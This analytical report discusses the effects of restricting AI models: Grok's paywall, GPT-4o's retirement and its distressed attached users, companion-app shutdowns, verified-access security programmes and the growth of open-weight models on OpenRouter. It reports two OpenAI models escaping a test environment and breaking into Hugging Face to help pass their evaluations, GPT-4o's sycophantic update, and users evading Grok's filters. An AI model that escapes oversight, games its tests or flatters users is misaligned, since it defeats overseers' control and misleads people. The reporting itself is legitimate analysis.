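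These numbers are invented, but xAI has records that could replace them. Leakage includes only the private use that the restriction caused. Estimating it would require knowing whether private requests rose when the public account closed, and in particular whether they came from people who had been refused in public. A count of private images after January would not be enough, because people had been making explicit images on Grok's website since August 2025.

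### Charging for the feature

xAI gave a reason for keeping image features behind a paywall. According to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026), it wanted to ensure that people who used the account to break the law or its policies "can be held accountable". Subscribers have payment details on file, so the company should find them easier to identify.

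Critics found this unconvincing. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert quoted by Nolan, said that people can give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that offenders are identified only after they have made the image. Ashley St. Clair said many of the accounts that targeted her were already verified. A spokesperson for the UK prime minister said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

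Lefkowitz (2026), as summarised by Fontana and colleagues, made a similar criticism in an audit of 43 incidents of targeted sexualisation. Lefkowitz identified substitute terms that users chose to evade the safeguards, and argued that the paid tier earned money from the feature without addressing the underlying risk. This criticism is fair for the first few days, when the announced change affected who could use the feature but not what it would produce. It is less fair to the restrictions as a whole, because X later blocked some edits for paying users too, and the paywall probably stopped many free users who never looked for the edit button.

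The Delft data can be used to test the accountability argument. By then, only subscribers were supposed to be able to generate images through the public account, so the 839 users behind the confirmed cases were presumably paying. Of these, 170 made more than one such request and accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each, in only a sample of their activity. If X was using payment details to find abusers, it was slow to stop these nine.

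So a few users were responsible for much of the remaining abuse, as in the earlier example where the most harmful users stayed. Closing those nine accounts could have removed a fifth of the confirmed cases, provided their owners did not return under other names or move to the private app.

### Regulators face the same split

Grok's channels are also subject to different legal rules. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Act did not cover that form of generation. AI Forensics found a similar gap in the EU's Digital Services Act, which applied to X but not to Grok's own website and apps. The group warned that harmful features could remain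 available there as pressure on X increased.

The investigations have been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open on 14 October, with no provisional decision. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

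The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached an outcome by 3 December. Vergnolle reports that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act had assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. An EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect in the week of 3 December. Vergnolle questions whether new rules will help more than vigorously enforcing the existing ones, but a ban on the tools themselves could at least reach private channels that the rules for social networks do not cover.

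## Attached users: GPT-4o and companion chatbots

The restrictions on Grok were meant to stop people from using a model to hurt others. When a model's own behaviour is the problem, the people most at risk may be the ones who like it best, and they may look for the same behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-4o comes close to this situation. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it launched in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. During that time, some users came to think of it as a friend or partner. OpenAI withdrew one version because it flattered people, began to switch sensitive conversations to other models, and finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though it gave other reasons for the retirement.

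### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also made the model validate people's doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

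The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it.

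Since users liked the faulty version, we can't assume that harm at the destination (h_d) would be zero, as it was in Olga's case.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. The restriction was probably almost painless, because the update had been fully available for only about three days, so few people can have grown attached to it, and everyone still had an earlier version of GPT-4o. But the rollback didn't show that the earlier version was free of sycophancy, and OpenAI says its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

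### Removal, return and automatic switching

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. Thousands protested within hours, and the company brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice a huge blow. Lai argues that being denied a choice turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights, although the data can show only an association. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they represent a vocal group rather than ChatGPT users in general.

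The next restriction was much narrower. In September, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, described a new safety system in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When a conversation touched on a sensitive or emotional topic, the system might switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model designed to handle such topics with extra care. It decided message by message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

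In principle, this switching removes GPT-4o where its faults could do most harm and leaves it in place for tasks such as recipes and homework. For attached users, though, the emotional conversations may have been the main attraction. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints that the switching interrupted established conversations and took people away from the models they preferred for emotional support. These complaints show that people noticed the change, but not whether the other models' answers were safer. Turley's statement concerned ChatGPT, so people who used GPT-4o through the API, where the customer specifies the model, presumably avoided the switching.

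### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so now because newer models had the improvements that GPT-4o's supporters had asked for, including better support for creative work and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and because GPT-5.2 accounted for the vast majority of use. Only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, and OpenAI said retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

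Safety was not among these reasons, but it may still have played a part. OpenAI had earlier presented lower levels of unhealthy emotional reliance as an advantage of GPT-5 over GPT-4o. Wu also quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in November 2025. But one employee's post isn't company policy, and the same announcement retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, which suggests a routine retirement of old models. OpenAI also kept selling access to GPT-4o through the API, which suggests it did not consider the model too dangerous to serve.

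The 0.1% figure amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. It also partly reflects OpenAI's decisions. By January, GPT-4o had stopped being the default more than five months before, so users had to seek it out, and the safety system sometimes replaced it even when they did. Those who still chose it every day were probably among its most attached users. A developer that looked only at their number could badly underestimate both the distress that retiring the model would cause and the harm from dependence that it might prevent.

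### What remained in the API

Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT closed one way to use the model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could keep using it for a few more weeks in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose). Several versions of GPT-4o also remained in the API, on different schedules.

| Where people could use GPT-4o | End of access |
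|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary conversations | 13 February 2026 |
| API: chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs for business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| API: version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API: versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

The API therefore offered a workaround for 11 months after the retirement, but perhaps not access to the version that people missed. In March 2025, OpenAI said that chatgpt-4o-latest gave developers the updated GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* notes that this version was meant for text chat only. OpenAI removed it from the API four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The newest version with a fixed date is from November 2024. Wu points out that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o, so from 17 February,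 API users could reach only an older one.

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January 2027 shutdown. Its policy normally promises at least six months, and the published timetable doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice. Customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will stop working on the same day. Some customers may be able to keep a retired model running for longer by paying for dedicated computing capacity.

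### Where the users went

For most people the default was another OpenAI model, because the company automatically continued their existing conversations on newer ones. Others discussed leaving. In one post reproduced by Lai, a user wondered whether it was time to get used to Google's Gemini. Users in the posts Wu analysed also discussed other companies' models, the API and earlier versions of GPT-4o.

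Wu's study, the larger of the two, covers 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag, published by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts by subject. Of the 57,419 posts with enough content to classify, 1,331 (2.3%) were mainly about alternatives and how to move to them. Far more were about OpenAI's response to the protest (15.3%) or experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%).

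The 2.3% is a share of posts, so it doesn't measure the share of users who moved. A person who switched to Gemini in August and was happy there had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag about saving GPT-4o, while someone who never looked for an alternative might have posted hundreds of times. The classification by subject is also uncertain, because Wu had not yet checked it against human judgment and nearly 23% of the classifiable posts fitted none of the eight subjects.

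Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. When Wu tested the classification of reasons on 200 posts, five AI models and one human researcher agreed moderately well. If many users found the alternatives inadequate, some may have given up on this kind of use, while others may have worked harder to recreate what they had lost. Neither Wu nor Lai counted how many people did either, or how many moved to the API or a rival. The values of s, w and d for GPT-4o are therefore unknown, although OpenAI could estimate part of w by checking which former ChatGPT users began paying for GPT-4o through the API.

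Soulmate was a smaller companion app for friendship or romance with an AI character, and its owner shut it down after organisational changes. Banks (2024), as summarised by Do and colleagues, collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. Many described the closure as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to preserve the relationship by recreating their companion on another platform.

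Whether people tried this depended partly on what they thought the companion was. According to Lai's account of the same study, those who saw it as portable, such as an idea or a set of data, might try to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was tied to the app were more likely to mourn it as permanently gone. The sample is too small to estimate how common each response is among companion users, but it does show a form of displacement that comparing models' default behavior would miss. A user who gives a new model detailed instructions to flatter and agree may reproduce much of the fault that led a developer to withdraw the old one.

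### Distress after 30 disruptions

For attached users, losing the chatbot is itself a further harm, so a restriction may hurt the same people it is meant to protect. The harms discussed earlier fell instead on honest users affected by restrictions aimed at fraudsters or hackers.

Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. The cases came from 19 platforms, including ChatGPT, and ranged from complete shutdowns to shorter conversation histories. Half had a safety or regulatory reason. Only eight came with any transition support, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model, a refund or mental health resources. In five cases, a company narrowed what users could discuss or role-play. All five had a safety or regulatory reason, and the company did not give adequate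 notice in any of them.

To measure the effects, the researchers collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities devoted to the chatbots. They had enough data for 19 of the 30 cases. They used automated classifiers to estimate the share of each day's posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to measure how positive and emotionally intense the grief-related language was.

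The researchers then used an interrupted time series, which projects an existing trend forward and looks for a break when something changes. They took 90 days of data before each disruption and 14 days after it. In simplified form, their model is

expected level = baseline + trend × day + influence of comparison forums + jump + change in trend × days since disruption

The last two terms apply only after the disruption. The jump is the immediate effect, and the change in trend shows whether that effect fades or grows. The comparison forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If a frightening news event made people more anxious everywhere, posts in these forums should reflect that too, and the model would not attribute the increase to the chatbot company. The researchers analysed all 19 cases together so that estimates for cases with little data could draw on the others.

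| Type of expression | Immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%, or two more posts in every thousand. The emotional intensity of grief-related language also rose, by about a quarter of its usual variation. The intervals for suicidal expression and grief include zero. Do and colleagues kept these results because they used a different standard, which limits the expected share of reported effects with the wrong sign to 5%. The evidence for a rise in suicidal expression is suggestive, but the possible harm is serious enough that developers should not ignore it.

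The reaction was stronger when a disruption removed or severely limited something people used to maintain the relationship. The odds of suicidal expression rose about 46% more in these cases than in the others, and the odds of loneliness about 35% more. Where companies offered no transition support, the odds of loneliness rose 49% more than where they did. That gap then narrowed by almost 4% a day, which would close it in about ten days. People may have recovered, but the loneliest may also have left the forum.

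### What Reddit posts can't show

Do and colleagues measured communities and did not follow individuals, so more anxious posts don't necessarily mean more anxious people. If a companion app changes and users who were already distressed post twice as often while contented users post no more than before, the share of distressed posts will rise even if nobody feels worse. People who post about a chatbot are also likely to be more involved with it than most users.

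The classifiers may also misread the language. Researchers trained them on forums about conditions such as depression and suicidal thoughts, where they were about 90% accurate. A user who writes that a companion has "died" may be grieving, joking or complaining about a software update, and a classifier trained on other forums could mistake one for another.

Do and colleagues included a change only if people lost all access to a companion or there was documented evidence of a negative reaction, so their cases probably make disruptions look worse than they usually are. The comparison of cases with and without transition support is even weaker, because companies chose whether to provide it. Those that did may also have been more considerate in other ways, or had calmer users, and 19 cases are too few to reliably separate these explanations from the effect of the support.

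An experiment that randomly assigned users different kinds of support before a model's planned retirement would be much stronger evidence. Until then, the Reddit results are a reason to treat distress as a harm caused by restriction, but they don't show how severe it is for an individual or whether it outweighs the harm of leaving a faulty model in place.

### Teenagers on Character.AI

Character.AI hosts chatbots that play characters, and in 2024 it reported about 3.5 million visitors a day. In October 2025, under intense legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. It had already introduced a version for teenagers that limited romantic and mature conversations. It phased in the new restriction, first limiting users under 18 to two hours of chat a day. Do and colleagues cite later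 research in which some users found losing access highly distressing.

Teenagers can get around this restriction by claiming to be older, or they can switch to another companion app. Do and colleagues measured neither this workaround nor this displacement. Some teenagers surely tried one or the other, but how many succeeded matters more. A later section considers what happened when other websites began checking ages.

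The workaround could be more harmful than the original use. A 15-year-old whom Character.AI mistakes for an adult escapes the ban and may also escape the limits in the version for teenagers. Suppose the adult version is twice as harmful to a teenager as the original use (h_w = 2h) and nobody moves to another app. The ban would then increase total harm if more than half of the affected teenagers got into the adult version. If 20% did, harm would fall by 60%. A company could reduce that share by estimating age from how people use the service instead of trusting the birthday they enter. OpenAI had introduced such age prediction in ChatGPT in most markets by January 2026, although such systems will also wrongly restrict some adults.

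Character.AI's own count of conversations by under-18s would be a poor measure of whether its age restriction worked, because the count would fall to almost zero even if many teenagers had lied about their age.

### Sudden or gradual withdrawal

Companies can soften a loss by giving notice or withdrawing a chatbot in stages, but both leave people exposed to the faulty model for longer. The evidence that notice reduces distress is mixed. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2026), described by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. In the Reddit data, however, adequate notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction. Over the next two weeks, the odds of expressing depression in cases without adequate notice rose by about 1.4% a day relative to cases with it, but that estimate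 is uncertain. Soulmate's users had about a week's notice, and many still grieved. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT two weeks ahead, and Wu found that protest posts peaked around the retirement date.

The trade-off depends on how harmful the model is. Suppose a flattering chatbot does one unit of harm a month to an attached user. Withdrawing it reduces this to 0.4 units on average, since some users find a replacement, but causes distress equal to three units. The withdrawal prevents 0.6 units of harm a month, so it takes five months to make up for the distress. Two weeks' notice would allow about 0.3 units of additional harm, and would be worthwhile if it cut the distress by more than a tenth. Six months' notice would allow 3.6 units, more than the total distress it could prevent. If a chatbot were encouraging users to harm themselves, even a few days' delay could do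 too much harm.

GPT-4o's withdrawal was gradual in practice, although OpenAI doesn't seem to have planned it that way. OpenAI replaced it as the default in August 2025, moved some sensitive conversations to other models in September and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. This gave most users six months to move on, but it also gave the most attached users more time with a model whose effect on them was the main safety concern. A company could reduce this conflict by immediately closing a faulty model to new users and giving existing users a short, fixed period to leave. This prevents new attachments without adding to anyone's grief. Acting early also gives users less time to become attached. The flattering update of April 2025 lasted days, while some people had been talking to GPT-4o for almost two years by February 2026.

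Transition support can also work against the purpose of a restriction. Letting people export their conversations is considerate when a company closes for lack of money, but if a company withdraws a chatbot because it encourages dependence, the exports could help users recreate the same personality elsewhere. If such support raised the remaining harm in the example above from 0.4 to 0.6 units a month, it would add 2.4 units of harm over a year, offsetting most of the distress it could at best prevent. Mental health resources, refunds and a chance to say goodbye carry less of this risk. Do and colleagues counted all of these as transition support, along with data exports and continued access to old models, so their results don't show which kind helped.

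## Movement to rival and open-weight models

Few of the people who lost GPT-4o left a record of where they went, but in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, published an account of its own move from restricted models to an open-weight one. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company had discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and its security staff wanted an AI model to analyze the attack log, which contained more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they included large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

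Running the model in house also meant that the log, which referred to stolen credentials, never left the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, to avoid refusals and to keep sensitive data from leaving. Better filters on hosted models would remove only the first of these reasons for using an open-weight model.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but others used it as one. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. The incident supports this familiar argument for one task, reading attack logs, and for one kind of user, a company with its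 own hardware and specialists. It does not show how many attackers the same safeguards had turned away.

Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch. Its business depends on open models, and Forlini notes that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had opposed policies that would restrict them. A small firm without graphics processors might have had to read the log by hand.

Days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were two of its own models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) explains that the models had escaped from a test environment and were looking for information to help them pass their evaluations. Safeguards on hosted models had therefore blocked the defender, while the attackers were models OpenAI was testing internally. Sherman argues that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would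 have had only the models that refused to help. This is a fair warning about blocking alternative models as well as the ways of reaching them, because defenders use those models too.

### Verified access for defenders

Verified-access programmes are meant to let responders in while keeping attackers out. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such programmes for security work when Hugging Face was attacked, and both have since reorganised them into tiers, Anthropic in October 2026.

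| Programme and tier | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations, for up to 75 people |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people |
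| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses only |

Hugging Face's log analysis would fall within the lowest tier of either programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, provide a government photo ID and describe their security work, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide their legal name, address and registration number. The Red Team tier also requires proof of competence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and show evidence of recent work.

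Other rules protect approved accounts from thieves. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key, because a stolen password would otherwise give a criminal the defender's wider permissions. Anthropic makes organisations in its lowest tier replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them.

Approved users get fewer refusals but still get some, and their approval may not cover the best model. At OpenAI, the Blue tier loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards for anyone without Red approval. If the newer models refuse a Blue user's request, GPT-6 Sol may still help, so an open-weight model only has to compete with that older model for the request.

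### The defenders who are left out

Independent researchers can join only the lowest tier of each programme. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it rejects individuals under 18. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These restrictions are reasonable ways to reduce the risk of misuse, but they also exclude some honest defenders, who then have the same reason as Hugging Face to use an open-weight model.

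The programmes also do little for people who rely on others for security. OpenAI forbids customers from extending Daybreak access to their clients. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to do security work for clients, but it does not yet accept applications for products that clients can prompt themselves.

Confidentiality concerns are harder to resolve with an identity check. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. It had a similar requirement before the October changes, although customers could set up a separate workspace for this purpose. Hugging Face could therefore have passed every check and still preferred a model on its own machines. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, which should satisfy some of them.

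Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved the researcher within three hours. According to the newsletter, Anthropic seemed to look for a public record, such as published research or conference talks, so someone less well known might wait longer. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but warns that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government.

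A two-day wait for approval may be acceptable for planned work, but it is long during an attack. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several groups of servers over a single weekend. A defender would need approval in advance and would need to be sure of keeping it. But OpenAI removed some individuals from the Blue tier after correcting an error in its own verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of success.

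### When the approved list fails

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, and offered it to selected testers. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access that same day, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. The group reportedly kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

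This is not known to have caused any harm, but checking customers is not enough if contractors can reach the model another way. Even a few leaked accounts could matter if skilled hackers got them.

Trusted users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, some early testers kept the preview version of Mythos, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Two weeks later, Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5, but only for US organisations. ENISA's work is defensive, and no identity check could have protected it from an order based on nationality. A foreign defender planning for such an order has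 good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

### Market share before and after the June restrictions

Usage data might show whether the June order and similar measures drove many people away from American models. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the platform OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. The article links growing interest in open models to the order against Anthropic and to OpenAI's agreement soon afterwards to let the government approve every GPT-5.6 customer.

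OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach models from dozens of companies through one API. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that it had more than 5 million developers as users in December 2025. They can usually switch models by changing the model's name in a request, which makes switching easier for them than for almost any other AI users. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps and businesses that buy directly from a model developer.

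Most of the shift towards open-weight models had already happened when the order came on 12 June, near the end of the period. That timing doesn't fit the idea that the restrictions caused the fall. The table gives open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Date | Open-weight share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 1 December 2025 | 31% | OpenRouter |
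| 2 June 2026 | 69% | Tunguz |
| Week of 9 November 2026 | 73% | OpenRouter |
| Week of 23 November 2026 | 78% | OpenRouter |

The first and last two figures come from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), and the June figure comes from a blog by the investor Tunguz. His figure covers only tokens that could be assigned to a named open or closed model, so it may not be exactly comparable with the others. If the figures are taken at face value, 38 of the 47 percentage points of growth came before the order.

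The rise of Chinese models also began before the order. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week ending 22 November, Chinese models led for the thirtieth week in a row, so the run began in the week of 27 April, more than six weeks before the order. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 13 September as the end of the twentieth week, which implies the same starting week.

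These weekly counts probably exaggerate the gap between the two countries. For the September week, Yicai Global attributes 61.2 trillion of the 127 trillion tokens to Chinese models and 21.8 trillion to American ones, leaving about a third unassigned. Its national totals for November appear to include only the nine most-used models, so they could omit much of the use of American companies with many smaller models.

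Closed models can also lose share without losing customers. Their share of the tokens OpenRouter processed fell from 69% in the first week of December 2025 to 22% in the last full week of November 2026. OpenRouter's weekly total rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion over the same period, so use of closed models rose roughly fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to about 55 trillion. Use of open-weight models grew much faster, and much of that growth may have been work that had never run on a closed model.

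Most of that work is automated. AI agents repeatedly send a model the same files and instructions during a task, so in October their average request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but 21% of requests. One company that moves a large automated job to a cheaper model can therefore affect the figures more than thousands of people switching chatbots.

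### Price, new releases and fear of losing access

Price explains a good deal of the shift. Closed models handle 27% of OpenRouter's tokens but receive nearly three-quarters of the spending, so they cost roughly eight times as much per token on average as open-weight models. That difference matters far more to a customer whose agent reads millions of tokens than to a person who asks a few questions. The spending figures also suggest that many customers have kept closed models for work where they think the extra quality is worth paying for.

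Tunguz observes that use of open models jumps when developers launch new ones and then stays at a higher level. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, almost exactly when the US order took effect. A sharp rise in total open-model use in the second half of June would therefore not be enough to show whether customers had reacted to the order or to a good free model.

Losing Fable 5 itself is unlikely to have affected the half-year figures much, because it had been on sale for only three days. In Hua's study of the suspension, most of the labelled work that could still be observed moved to another Claude model.

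Fear of future restrictions could affect many more people than the suspension did. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded an AI music company and lost access to Fable 5, told Hürriyet Daily News that the episode was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, head of Barndoor AI, said that depending on one model makes a product much less reliable if that model suddenly disappears. But the same article reports that open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive. Chan and O'Brien also attribute Chinese models' popularity in the United States to affordability and efficiency.

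These statements show that fear of losing access is a real motive, but two business people can't tell us how common it is. Michels also describes something closer to insurance than to departure. He said large companies used to buy from either Anthropic or OpenAI, and now "no one buys only one". Such a company may stay with its first supplier for years while being ready to leave within a day.

Later restrictions are less effective when customers have already prepared to switch models. An unprepared customer who loses a model has to find a replacement, test it and rewrite instructions. If customers do this work in advance, more of them will move to another model after the next restriction (a higher d) and fewer will give up (a lower s). Honest users then lose less, but so do prepared users with bad intentions.

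OpenRouter could estimate the effect of the June order better than outsiders can. It could compare accounts that used Fable 5 during its first three days with accounts that had similar spending and tasks but had not used it, looking at how much work each group moved to open-weight models over the following months. Prices and new releases would affect both groups, so a difference between them would be better evidence of displacement. This comparison would still miss people who had never used Fable 5 but were worried by what happened to it.

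### How easily people switch

People who already use several chatbots may need only a few seconds to switch when one is restricted. For *One Is Not Enough* (2026), Pyo, Lee and colleagues collected 129 diary entries about AI model use from ten people aged 23 to 29 over four days, then interviewed them. Every participant had a main model and at least one other for checking, polishing or special tasks. All ten used Gemini and nine also used ChatGPT, so everyone would still have had a chatbot if either had disappeared.

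Some users switched models readily. One computer science student said he switched as soon as another model scored higher on objective tests. Others checked one model's answer by pasting it into a second. Someone who does this every day could take a refused request to the second model with almost no extra effort.

Four participants sometimes stayed with a familiar model because they did not want to explain themselves again. A wildlife photographer said that Gemini knew he was crazy about birds, while Claude would just think he was "a weirdo". People like him may put up with a restriction that affects only part of what they do, because they would lose this personal history by switching. But a fraudster who uses the model as a tool may have little such history to lose.

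Pyo and colleagues recruited only people who regularly used at least two services, so their study can't show how common this is. The participants were also free to choose between models, and none had just lost access to one.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite situation. Ten frequent users in South Korea gave up all AI chatbots for four working days and wrote 200 diary entries about the moments when they missed them. They turned to search engines, which now felt slow, or asked other people for help, which some found more useful than a chatbot. Several accepted lower standards, including a graduate student who stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to her professor.

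Some also postponed tasks until the four days were over, so measuring a restriction over a short period may be misleading. If a company switches off a feature for a week and use of similar tools doesn't rise, some users may be waiting rather than giving up, and might move to a rival if the feature stayed off for months.

The study is limited as evidence about displacement because its participants were volunteers who knew when they would get their chatbots back and had agreed not to use any rival. One said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, so the study may have missed people with the most urgent needs. Oh and colleagues report that one participant preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok over asking another person. Others felt people who didn't use AI put themselves at a disadvantage at work. Staff whose employer blocks one chatbot may therefore be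 tempted to use another without permission, although the study did not test this.

The two studies together cover 20 mostly young people who were doing legitimate work. They help explain why someone might stop, wait or switch, but they can't supply values for s and d.

### How long a restriction can matter

Users gain little from switching until another model can do the same job. Whether an open-weight model can do it depends on how far it trails closed models in capability.

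The gap between open-weight and closed models was small by the summer of 2026. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, was on par with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 came out after Opus 4.7, which Anthropic introduced on 16 April, so GLM-5.2 caught up with it within about two months. But Anthropic had stronger models by then, having announced Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 a few days before GLM-5.2. The lag behind the strongest closed models was therefore longer than the lag behind those most customers could use.

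According to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report, the open-weight model Kimi K3, released in July, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Claude Opus 5 scored 61. This four-point gap was the smallest recorded up to that point. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so it may have widened again.

A broad index is also a poor measure of any one danger. An open model can be good enough to read attack logs or write a convincing invoice but still be far behind at finding unknown flaws in a well-protected browser. Restricting help with logs or invoices may already be too late to stop a determined user, while restricting the search for browser flaws could still matter for some time. A few months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag in general ability, but a developer should test the particular task it wants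 to restrict.

A model that can do the job may still be too expensive to run. From early January to late November 2026, the average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84%. This average does not track the price of a fixed level of ability, because customers were also moving to cheaper models. If closed models had cost eight times as much as open ones throughout, the rise in open-weight models' share of tokens from 31% to 78% would by itself have cut the average price by about 56%. Agents also reread a lot of stored text, for which providers charge less.

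The price people paid for their own requests, as opposed to agents' requests, fell more slowly, from $0.82 per million tokens in early January to $0.41 in early November. This too is only a rough guide, because customers may have been buying better models by the end of the year, in which case the price of any given ability would have fallen faster than this.

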